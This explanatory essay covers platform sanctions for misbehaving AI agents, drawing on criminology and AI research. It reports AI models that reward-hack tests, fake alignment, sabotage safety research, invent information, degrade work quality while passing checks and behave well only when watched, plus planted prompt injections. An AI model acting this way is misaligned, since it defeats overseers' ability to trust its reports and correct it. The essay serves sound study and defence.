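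It is also possible that police just watch labelled youths more closely and so catch them more often. Petrosino and colleagues answer that in five trials the processed youths reported more offending. Self-reports are the right kind of evidence because they don't depend on police attention, but the difference was not statistically significant.

#### Two sudden changes in Texas

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, found a nearly random test of the felony label for adults in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. Courts there can defer a finding of guilt. The defendant admits the offence and serves the same kind of supervision as in ordinary probation. Defendants who complete it never have a felony conviction.

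In 1994, a change in the law abruptly cut the use of this and similar options by 24 percentage points for certain drug and property offences. In 2007, their use rose by 18 points for low-risk defendants after voters unexpectedly rejected a plan to expand the jail. People charged just before and just after each date were otherwise much alike, so any sudden difference in their later lives is probably due to the change.

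Most defendants would have received the same treatment on either side of the date, so the researchers scaled up the difference in later convictions. With invented numbers, if diversion fell by 24 percentage points and the share of defendants with a later conviction rose by 6 points, the effect on those who lost diversion would be 6 / 0.24 = 25 points.

First-time felony defendants who avoided a conviction were about 45% less likely to be convicted of anything in the following ten years, and had 75% fewer convictions in total. In the 1994 group, their employment rate was 49% higher and their earnings nearly doubled. The results for crime were very similar at both dates, even though one change made treatment harsher and the other made it more lenient.

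These results favour the second route, lost opportunities. Time served in prison or jail hardly differed between the two groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. Those who avoided a conviction found work in industries that people with criminal records have trouble entering. The benefit of avoiding a conviction disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with people who already had a felony record, as expected if the damage comes from getting a first record.

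Defendants who break the terms of a deferral can still be convicted of the original offence, and that threat may explain part of the result. But successful deferrals lasted less than three years on average, while the benefits remained after twenty years.

The results for first offenders in the juvenile trials differ from those in Texas and Florida. In the three trials that included only first offenders, court processing seemed to help, though the result could be due to chance. Petrosino and colleagues found the worst results among juveniles with long records. One possible explanation is that American juvenile records are often closed to employers, so a first appearance in court may frighten a 14-year-old without doing much harm to their job prospects.

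Harsher punishment sometimes deters reoffending. *Second chance*, by Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, cites a study in which drunk drivers who were punished less severely were more likely to reoffend. Labelling and deterrence can both be real, so whether a sanction reduces crime depends on which effect is larger for the people punished.

The Texas result is the most useful of these for software because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels. A platform that looks up an agent on a list of offenders does much the same thing as an employer who runs a background check. The agent's operator loses the income, and can respond to incentives just as a job-seeker does.

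### Shaming the act or the person

John Braithwaite argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that disapproval can reduce or increase crime, depending on how people express it. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act, treats the offender as a decent person who did wrong, and ends with some sign of forgiveness. Stigmatising shaming treats the offender as a bad person and continues indefinitely. Braithwaite expected the first to reduce crime and the second to push people towards groups of other outcasts, where nobody disapproves of them.

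His ideas influenced restorative conferences, in which an offender meets the victim and both families and agrees with them on how to repair the harm. Two of the trials that Petrosino and colleagues include show how hard conferences are to evaluate. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, more than half of the young people assigned to a conference refused and went through the courts. In an Australian trial with young property offenders, those assigned to a conference were more likely to have a new offence on record, but the court group admitted to somewhat more offending in interviews.

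Later evidence is a little more favourable. Strang and colleagues (2013) combined ten randomised trials in which offenders and victims had agreed beforehand to take part, and found modestly less repeat offending after conferences. This is consistent with Braithwaite's theory but doesn't prove it, because a conference differs from a courtroom in many ways besides the kind of shame involved. The finding also covers only offenders who were willing to meet their victims.

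For an AI agent, the corresponding difference would be between a record of a particular violation and a general description such as "malicious agent". Researchers have tested something like this on language models, but during training.

### The same act under a different description

A language model behaves as though it had a picture of what kind of assistant it is, and a small amount of training can change that picture a great deal. Nobody has shown that a model has a self-image in the human sense.

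Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to general misbehaviour, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Emergent misalignment also made some agents file false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment.

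In a second version, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. Models trained on these examples didn't become generally misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that, with such a request, writing the code didn't imply that the assistant had bad intentions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in training of the kind Anthropic uses for its own models. The models trained on programming tasks with automatic tests they could fool, and they learned to cheat. They then began to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers added a line during training that described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

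This is quite close to Lemert's two stages. The rule-breaking is identical in both versions, but it counts as evidence of a bad character in only one. The important difference from a platform's flag is that the description in these experiments is present while training changes the model, whereas a flag arrives after training and changes nothing inside the model.

#### When calling a model evil helps

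Inoculation prompting means describing bad behaviour as acceptable or expected during training. One version seems to contradict labelling theory. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the bad training examples reduced general misbehaviour when the sentence was later removed.

A plausible explanation is that the sentence accounts for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn that it behaves badly in general. The label protects the model because it applies only to a temporary role. A label that followed an agent everywhere would not protect it, and might make its behaviour worse.

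In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that the misbehaviour can also come back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" sentence, then tested it with other instructions. Even harmless ones, such as telling the model it was "maximally truth-seeking", led to misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1.

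In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, always in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in most models when the instruction was later removed. When it was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also said "Hitler" when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

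That last result suggests that a notice forbidding a misbehaving agent from doing something might trigger that behaviour, if the model's training included bad examples with similar wording. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the risk seems confined to models trained on such examples, which a platform usually can't identify.

Training a model on good behaviour afterwards doesn't fully remove the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. It then looked almost perfectly well behaved. But when they asked for answers formatted as code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

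#### Telling a model that cheating is fine

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the cheating experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misbehaviour in other scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague.

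Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these tests. Those trained with a line saying that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never cheated. These results independently confirm both findings, although Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which the line had no measurable benefit.

They also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and papers in which cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the articles. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the articles.

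Similar articles did work when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny invented a link between cheating and judging actions only by their consequences, and models that were trained on the articles and then learned to cheat made more such judgements. They attribute the difference to ordinary training text, which already links cheating with bad character too strongly for a few hundred million words of new text to break the link.

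This suggests that a model's description of its own character is poor evidence of how it will behave after further training, so we learn little from an agent saying it has accepted or rejected a label. A bad association may also be easier to create than to remove, though the evidence covers only one model and one kind of cheating.

### Stories about dangerous AI

A label can also reach a model through its training data. Newspapers and blogs covered the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, and later models have probably been trained on that coverage. If they learn from such stories that AI agents fight back when people refuse them, publicity about one bad agent could make others behave worse.

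To test this idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They described situations to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. Some questions covered the same situations as stories added to the training text, while others came from a textbook and had no matching stories.

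| Training text | Bad choices, matching situations | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the text. Good stories had a far larger effect than bad ones, which made no difference on the textbook questions. After the usual further training to make the models helpful and safe, the models given good stories still did best, and even those given bad stories did better than those given ordinary text.

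The effect may also fade in stronger models. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either good or bad AIs, and then trained it in reasoning. The two versions still differed on questions like those in the stories. In more realistic conversations they mostly behaved alike, and when they acted as agents there was no significant difference on average. In a few tests, the version trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better.

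So stories about dangerous AI probably do less harm than the theory of self-fulfilling labels predicts. This may be because, as the OpenAI researchers suggest, training on text about misbehaviour also makes it easier for a model to learn what to avoid.

Other work suggests that good influences can spread much as bad ones do. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models given different documents about how they should behave ended up with different values, even though their subsequent training was identical. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding good behaviour in some fields improved it in others.

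### Labels that other agents can see

A label can also change how other agents treat the model that carries it. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put nine to 25 agents in a group and varied only whether the agents could see each agent's model family, such as Qwen or Gemma.

In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. In the other, called Exclusion, they had to agree on which agents to remove. In each round, every agent voted to remove one agent and sent a message to two others. Any agent that received about two thirds of the votes was removed. The group succeeded if it shrank to a set size before time ran out. No agent gained anything by surviving or by protecting its own family.

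Even so, the groups split along the labels. The researchers scored how closely clusters of agreeing agents matched the families, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). In Exclusion, the score was 0.02 to 0.08 without labels and 0.55 to 0.76 with them. When the researchers gave agents false labels, the clusters followed those instead of the real families. Meaningless colours divided the agents at least as sharply, with a score of 0.95 in one case.

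The split made groups with labels less likely to finish the Exclusion game than groups without them, by 11% for groups of nine and 39% for groups of twelve. With nine agents in three families of three, six votes were enough to remove an agent, so two families could outvote the third, but no family could remove anyone by itself.

None of these labels was an accusation. If agents sort themselves by colour, they would likely also sort themselves by a mark such as "previously banned", and probably more sharply. This is a guess, because a mark of misconduct, unlike a colour, gives other agents a good reason to be careful. It also isn't clear that their caution would make the marked agent behave worse. In the Exclusion game, an agent that lost the vote left, so we can't tell what it would have done next.

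### Closed doors and bad company

The other two routes don't require the model to change. A blocklist that many platforms share could produce both.

Suppose a market has 90 honest traders and 10 crooked ones, and 80 of the honest traders refuse to deal with agents on the list. An agent on the list can still deal with the other 10 honest traders and all 10 crooked ones, so the share of its possible partners who are crooked has risen from a tenth to half.

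The list also changes which work is more profitable. Suppose the agent's operator earns 0.1 a day from each honest trader the agent can reach, or a total of 4 a day by helping the crooked ones. Before the listing, the agent can reach 90 honest traders, so honest trade brings in 9 a day. Afterwards it can reach only 10, and honest trade brings in 1. An operator who cares only about money will then switch, even if they resent nothing and don't think of the agent as criminal.

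This works the same way if the flag was wrong, which makes false positives more harmful. In the earlier calculation, the loss from removing a good agent was c = 5. If one in five wrongly listed agents goes on to do 10 units of harm, c rises to 7. With p = 0.8 and m = 1.5 as before, the net gain from each exclusion falls from 1 to 0.6.

A blocklist can do this damage only if operators can't easily give a listed agent a new name. Lasting identifiers make bans harder to escape, even when the label is mistaken.

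The list could also push flagged agents together, as could a platform that puts them all in one probationary pool. Petrosino and colleagues mention mixing with delinquent peers as another possible reason why court processing backfires on juveniles. Online communities that leave a large platform together also sometimes become more toxic. Agents can organise themselves when they have somewhere to meet. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents used a shared message board to assign each other roles and tasks that nobody had designed.

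In their own experiment, agents were also more likely to adopt the votes of others with the same label. If a label for offenders has the same effect, flagged agents in a pool would listen to one another more than to anyone else. A pool of spammers might then share ways to avoid detection, and a wrongly flagged agent could pick up bad habits. The risk would be much lower for agents that keep no memory and can't message each other.

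### Following a marked agent

The experiments with models change their training or prompts. None labels a deployed agent as banned and then tracks its behaviour, so the size of any labelling effect on real agents is unknown. The evidence that self-image matters comes mostly from training, and a ban doesn't change an agent's training unless the operator trains it further on the episode. The argument that lost opportunities make behaviour worse rests on evidence about people and on simple incentives. It seems more likely than the self-image argument to apply to agents already in use.

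A platform could measure the effect much as the Texas study did. Suppose its detector gives every agent a score from 0 to 1 and the platform publicly flags those above 0.8. Agents that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably almost identical apart from the flag. If those just above the line then behave noticeably worse than those just below it, the flag is the likely cause. The researchers would have to check that operators can't nudge their agents' scores under the line, and to see what the agents do on other sites. A model provider could track agents across sites more easily than a single platform could, at least for agents that keep using its model.

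## When to exclude and what else can be done

The calculation so far compares exclusion only with doing nothing. But a platform can also slow down a flagged agent, hold its work for review, hide its posts or write to its operator, and any of these might reduce harm more than a ban would.

Suppose a milder measure prevents a share s of a real offender's harm. It costs a good agent a share k of what exclusion would cost it, and it takes up w units of the platform's attention. Leaving deterrence out, the net gains are:

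- exclusion: p·h·(1 − r·m) − (1 − p)·c
- milder measure: p·h·s − (1 − p)·k·c − w

With the earlier invented figures (p = 0.8, h = 10, r = 0.5, m = 1.5, c = 5), exclusion gains 1. Suppose a rate limit halves the offender's harm, does a fifth as much harm to a good agent as a ban would, and takes 1 unit of attention. It gains 4 − 0.2 − 1 = 2.8, so it is the better choice. But if new accounts are expensive and the offender has nowhere else to go, r might be 0.1. Exclusion then gains 5.8, well above the rate limit's 2.8.

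| | Favours exclusion | Favours keeping the agent in view |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One act can do grave or permanent damage | Damage is small and someone can undo it |
| Flag | Anyone can check the evidence | A rival's word or a detector's guess |
| Re-entry | A new identity is slow or costly to get | A new account is free |
| Outside option | Few other places have victims or a usable model | The agent can easily move somewhere with less oversight |
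| Operator | Unknown, or part of the problem | Known and willing to fix the agent |

Grave harm is a weaker reason for exclusion than it looks. If h is 100 and the rate limit halves the harm, exclusion gains 19 and the rate limit gains 38.8. Gravity matters mostly because a single act can often cause grave harm. An agent that wants to publish a working virus needs only one upload, so a limit of ten uploads a day prevents almost nothing. If the rate limit prevents only a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), it gains 6.8, well below the 19 from exclusion.

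Exclusion can also be short. Suppose a one-day suspension does 0.1 units of harm to a good agent and prevents 2 units of harm by a real offender. The suspension is worthwhile if the probability p that the agent is an offender is above about 5%, so a platform can reasonably suspend an agent on weak evidence while it looks for better evidence. But rivals could keep an honest agent suspended for weeks by reporting it every day.

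### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the ones that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start small and grow with repeated or more serious violations. A small first penalty reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an unusual emergency could cause lasting resentment.

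This evidence comes from case studies of human communities. Those communities also had good monitoring and cheap ways to settle disputes, so it is hard to say how much the graduated penalties contributed.

Starting with small penalties has an advantage that doesn't depend on human psychology. A mistaken warning does very little harm to a good agent, and the platform gets to see what the agent does next. But every real offender also gets only a light penalty for its first offence. If accounts are free, an operator can get another first warning by opening a new account, so the penalties need to follow the operator.

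*Deliberative Curation* adapts the idea to agents that may not remember being warned. Its rate limits make each harmful act take longer, and suspending a privilege limits what the agent can damage. The protocol also publishes the rules and each agent's current standing, so an agent can check them before it starts work. Coordinated manipulation counts far more towards a ban than poor content does.

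The protocol treats faulty agents separately from deliberate offenders. It takes random errors as a sign of a malfunction, and errors that consistently favour one side as a sign of intent. A malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. The operator can also request quarantine by reporting the fault. Time in quarantine doesn't count towards a ban, but if nobody repairs the agent before a deadline, the ordinary penalties begin. This seems sensible, though a deliberate offender could add random errors to pass as broken.

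Nobody has shown that these sanctions work on agents. The protocol's author, Steven Johnson, simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs for each of two mixes of good and bad agents. No agent broke enough rules to receive even the lowest penalty, and switching the sanctions off changed nothing. Either the reputation system had already reduced the bad agents' influence, or the thresholds were too lenient. The paper reports that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents were wrongly sanctioned in one mix and 6.8% in the other. But it reports the same percentages with sanctions switched off, so those figures can't be right.

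### Quarantine and probation

Reddit quarantines a forum by keeping it out of searches and recommendations and showing visitors a warning before they enter. In *Quarantined!*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2022) studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, a forum known for misogyny, and r/The_Donald. The number of newcomers fell by 79.5% on r/TheRedPill and 58% on r/The_Donald, but existing members used as much misogynistic and racist language as before.

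So the quarantines kept new people out but didn't improve the behavior of existing members. This evidence is about people, but the effect on newcomers should partly apply to AI agents, because an agent that sells fake products also needs strangers to find it. Hiding it from search would reduce its reach and give it little reason to change its name. A warning page would do less to keep other agents away, since a program can click through one instantly. Quarantine would do very little to stop an agent that emails its victims directly. A visible restriction also gives its target time to prepare, as r/The_Donald's moderators did when they built their own website.

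Probation restricts what an agent can do instead of who can find it. The platform might let it read but not publish, or hold each purchase until a person approves it. This can prevent nearly all of an offender's harm, but every held action takes up someone's time. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds the cap, because tired reviewers start approving everything. It is also probably better to spread agents on probation among well-behaved ones than to put them all in one pool, where they could learn from each other.

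### Hidden restriction

Shadow banning, which hides an agent's posts without telling the agent or its operator, delays re-entry. Suppose an operator opens a new account one day after a visible ban. The agent loses one day in a 30-day month, so r is about 0.97. If the ban is hidden and the operator takes nine days to notice it, then one more to open a new account, the agent loses ten days and r falls to about 0.67.

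Hiding an agent's posts without telling its operator delays the worst offenders least. A professional spammer can use a second account to check every few minutes whether the first one's posts are visible. If the platform flags a hobbyist's agent by mistake, the hobbyist has no reason to check and may pay for months of posts that nobody sees.

The main objection to shadow banning is that it deceives people, and operators can't appeal a sanction or repair a fault they don't know about. Reddit announced in 2015 that visible suspensions would replace shadow bans for most human users. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict the visibility of a post. It makes an exception for high-volume deceptive commercial content, which is roughly the case where shadow banning makes most sense.

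A platform can keep its detection methods secret without hiding the sanction. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents shouldn't know exactly what triggers the limits that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't stay just below the threshold. The platform could still tell the operator that a limit applies, and for how long.

### Stepping in before the act

All of these measures begin after something has gone wrong. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes an attempt to catch failures earlier. The paper uses "rogue" to mean confused, not hostile.

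The main test is a detective game for two agents. One knows what the culprit looks like, and the other knows what all the suspects look like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone. The accusation ends the game, so a single careless one ruins the work of both agents.

The monitor measures an agent's uncertainty. When a language model writes a suspect's number, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Uncertainty is low if one number gets nearly all the probability, but if several numbers share it, the model is close to guessing. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these measurements from earlier games to predict whether the current game would succeed. When the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold, they wiped the conversation and let the agents start again.

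With ten suspects, agents running on the model Qwen-2.5-72B won 59.8% of games without any intervention, 70.1% when the monitor could restart the game once, and 72.2% when it could restart it twice for each agent. In a version where all the agents had the same role, the gains across three models were 4 to 7 percentage points. Barbi and colleagues also report gains on programming tasks, but of at most 2.5%. In a shared fishery, the fish survived in 11 of 20 games (55%), up from 7 of 20 (35%), but that difference could easily be chance.

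The restarts made detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on average. The researchers read 50 cases in which the monitor had stepped in. In 48% an agent had given false information, and in 28% it had repeated itself, forgotten its role or missed something it had been told. In the remaining 24% they found nothing wrong. Such false alarms are much easier to accept when they add a few turns to a game than when they lead to an agent losing its account.

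Barbi and colleagues also tried resetting only the agent that had triggered the alarm and leaving the conversation as it was. The agents then won 56.6% of games, no better than without intervention, probably because the errors were still in the conversation, where the agents would read them again. If so, removing a faulty agent may achieve little unless someone also removes what it wrote.

An episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, supports this. According to Reid and colleagues, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans kept telling them it didn't exist. Banning o3 on the first day would have left the file in place.

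This kind of monitor detects uncertainty, so it wouldn't catch a malicious agent that is sure of what it is doing. The monitor also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a platform usually doesn't have. A platform can instead guard against hostile agents by delaying the actions that matter most. Reid and colleagues list human approval for large transactions and a waiting period before a deal becomes final.

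### Explanations and appeals

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. People who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. Moderators chose when to explain, so part of the difference may reflect which users or forums got explanations.

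Explaining a sanction to an AI agent helps only if the explanation can change how the agent behaves later. An agent with memory might keep the explanation, but otherwise the platform has to send it to the operator or show it to the agent at the start of each session. The platform should name the act and explain how to put it right, which fits Braithwaite's advice on shaming. Such a notice may also reduce the risk of retaliation, if agents attack mainly when a refusal leaves them no other way to reach their goal.

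Explanations also help offenders evade detection. A spammer who learns that the platform flags accounts for sending 50 messages an hour will send 49. The platform can avoid most of this problem by saying what the violation was but not how it detected it.

The dispute procedure in *Deliberative Curation* is a useful model for appeals, although it was designed for disputes about content. A new panel with none of the original reviewers decides each dispute, and each agent can file only a limited number of disputes per period. Panel members can't see each other's votes until voting closes. Hidden voting was the most valuable feature in Johnson's simulations. Without it, the share of accepted contributions that were good fell by more than eight percentage points, partly because some agents were programmed to copy the voter with the best reputation. Language models also tend to agree with each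 other, so hidden votes would probably help a panel of real agents too.

The Meta cases showed how hard it is to know whether an appeal system works. Slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue, a test Reid and colleagues list, could help. If a platform adds 100 bans it knows to be wrong and the reviewers uphold 15, a fair estimate is that innocent agents lose about 15% of their appeals.

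### Sanctions on the operator

Firing or suing an AI agent does not deter it, but its operator has money and a reputation to lose and can repair the agent. In *Deliberative Curation*, the higher levels of penalty include notifying the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and bring it back.

A simulation called SWARM shows why a penalty has to reach someone who can respond. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes simulated agents that traded with each other, where each trade had some probability of being harmful. As the agents were charged for a growing share of the harm, their total benefit fell from 262 to −67, but the average probability of harm stayed at exactly 0.315 because they followed fixed scripts and did not change their behavior. In a companion experiment where the system accepted trades more selectively,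 harm fell by 34% and total benefit recovered. An operator can react to a fine, but one who never reads their messages is unlikely to respond, much like the scripted agents.

Collecting fines is difficult when operators can disappear, so a platform could ask for a deposit in advance. In the earlier example, a ban deterred an operator only if it cost them more than 40, so a deposit of 41 would be enough. An honest operator gets the deposit back on leaving, so at 5% interest it costs them about 2 a year, much less than an entry fee of the same size. However, poor operators might be unable to raise the money, and a mistaken flag would cost an honest operator 41. SWARM includes deposits among its possible controls, but Aiersilan and Savitt didn't test the effect of deposits separately.

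The hardest part is finding the operator, as the cases of Tom and the matplotlib agent showed. A sanction on the operator also punishes all of that operator's agents. This is fair if the operator was careless, but not if someone hijacked one of the agents.

### What strict rules cost everyone else

Aiersilan and Savitt also used SWARM to compare whole sets of rules. Their main finding was that strict governance was no safer than having no rules, while total benefit was 40% lower. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simulation without rules had two bad agents out of five, while the strict one had four out of seven. Harmful trades also did more damage in the strict one. If harm was equally likely despite a much worse population, the rules may have prevented some of it.

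A better-controlled test changed only the rule for freezing agents. The system temporarily froze an agent when the average probability of harm in its trades exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold was stricter.

| Freezing threshold | Average probability of harm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

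The two highest thresholds gave identical results, presumably because neither froze any agents for harmful trades. Compared with them, a threshold of 0.35 reduced the probability of harm by 8% and total benefit by 26%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. The strictest threshold, 0.20, had the highest probability of harm and the lowest total benefit. An ordinary trade had about a 0.3 probability of harm, so this threshold probably froze honest agents along with the bad ones.

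These agents don't adapt, so exclusion can't deter them, and the test covers only incapacitation. With five runs per setting, the smaller differences could be noise. But the result shows that moderate exclusion can help in a system where stricter exclusion does harm, and a platform may have to try several thresholds to find the right one.

### Who is able to isolate an agent

The report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia lists possible controls and sorts them by who can use them, without prescribing any in particular.

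An organisation that runs every agent in a system can do the most about a misbehaving agent. Its reviewers can stop the agent, take away its tools, undo its recent actions or switch the work to humans. The organisation also has to stop any helper agents that the excluded agent started, because these may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge. The report suggests that an agent pass a shutdown on to its helpers, and that helpers have a time limit in case it doesn't.

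In a market shared by several organisations, the owner can limit or suspend agents automatically. In one of the report's examples, a marketplace suspends sellers' agents from trading after detecting suspiciously matching price rises. The participants can agree beforehand who will settle disputes and what evidence will count.

Nobody can remove an agent from the entire open internet. Agents could carry credentials that others can check, but without a central authority there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been revoked. Credentials that expire quickly help, though they are awkward for an agent that runs for months. An organisation can still protect itself by treating every unknown agent as untrusted and deciding in advance when to break off contact.

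### The case for firm exclusion

A fair argument for firm exclusion is that milder measures leave a dangerous agent connected. A rate-limited agent can still send a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. AI Village banned o3 only after the agent had repeatedly spread false information for months, and an earlier ban would have saved the other agents a lot of wasted work.

Human review also takes time. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 293 agents in one sweep. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 49 hours, while software could ban them all in a second. For a platform run by volunteers, that difference may be reason enough to ban automatically. It is a good reason not to hold every case for human review, but a weak reason to choose bans over rate limits and deposits, which software can also apply.

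The most worrying objection is that some agents may behave well only while someone is watching. Such an agent would pass any probation and then go back to misbehaving. In one SWARM scenario, three of the eight agents deliberately did as much harm as they could without triggering a freeze. The average probability of harm rose to 0.353, and every run failed the researchers' criteria for success. In another experiment, an agent cut its costs by 98% by doing steadily worse work, and still passed every pass-or-fail check. Aiersilan and Savitt caught it by tracking its average quality over time.

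Exclusion has the same weakness to some extent, since a platform can't ban an agent it hasn't caught. But a platform has to reliably catch an agent only once to ban it, while probation works only if the platform can reliably judge whether the agent has reformed. So when a platform has good evidence that an agent hides its misbehaviour from monitors, it should give good conduct on probation very little weight. Reid and colleagues describe getting such evidence by telling an agent in some runs that nobody is monitoring it and comparing its behaviour with its behaviour in the other runs.

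### Three cases

#### An agent spreading malicious code

Suppose an agent publishes a useful tool in a public directory, and the tool secretly copies its users' passwords. Anyone can inspect the code or run it in isolation, so p might be 0.95. One upload can do great damage, so let h be 100. Even if r·m is 0.75, the net gain from exclusion is 0.95 × 100 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 5 = 23.5, so the directory should suspend the agent immediately.

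The directory should also remove the tool and warn everyone who has installed it, because the tool will keep stealing passwords after its author has gone. Warning the model's provider and other directories would make it harder for the operator to continue elsewhere.

A platform can wait a few days before permanently banning the operator of a misbehaving agent, because the agent may have been following hidden instructions from a stranger. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours. If so, the operator is a victim too, and the platform should let the agent back once the operator has secured it.

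#### A marketing agent accused by a rival

A rival's report is weak evidence because the rival gains customers if the platform removes the accused agent. With p = 0.4 and the other figures as before, the net benefit of exclusion is 0.4 × 10 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 5 = −2, so exclusion would do more harm than good.

The platform can pause the advertisement and check its claims. Suppose this prevents half of a real offender's harm, harms an honest agent a twentieth as much as a ban would, and takes 0.5 units of attention. The gain is 2 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 1.35. If the claims are false, the platform should warn the agent, check it more closely, and exclude it if it keeps lying. If they are true, the platform should give the rival's next report less weight.

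If the advertisement could seriously hurt someone, for example by promoting a fake cancer drug, the platform should instead suspend the agent while it checks, even though the report came from a rival.

#### A faulty agent with a responsive operator

Suppose a purchasing agent has a bug that makes it submit some orders three times. The flag is accurate, but the agent has no bad intent to deter, and sellers can cancel the extra orders. The platform should tell the operator which orders were wrong and hold new ones until the operator fixes the bug. If the operator fixes it within a day, nearly all of the harm stops and the market keeps an honest customer. A ban would also stop the extra orders, but the operator might take the faulty agent to another market where nobody has noticed the bug.

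The hold needs a deadline, perhaps a week. An operator who promises a repair and never delivers it is no longer responsive, and other people shouldn't have to keep cancelling orders. If the bug does something irreversible, such as deleting a seller's records, the platform should cut the agent off before writing to the operator.
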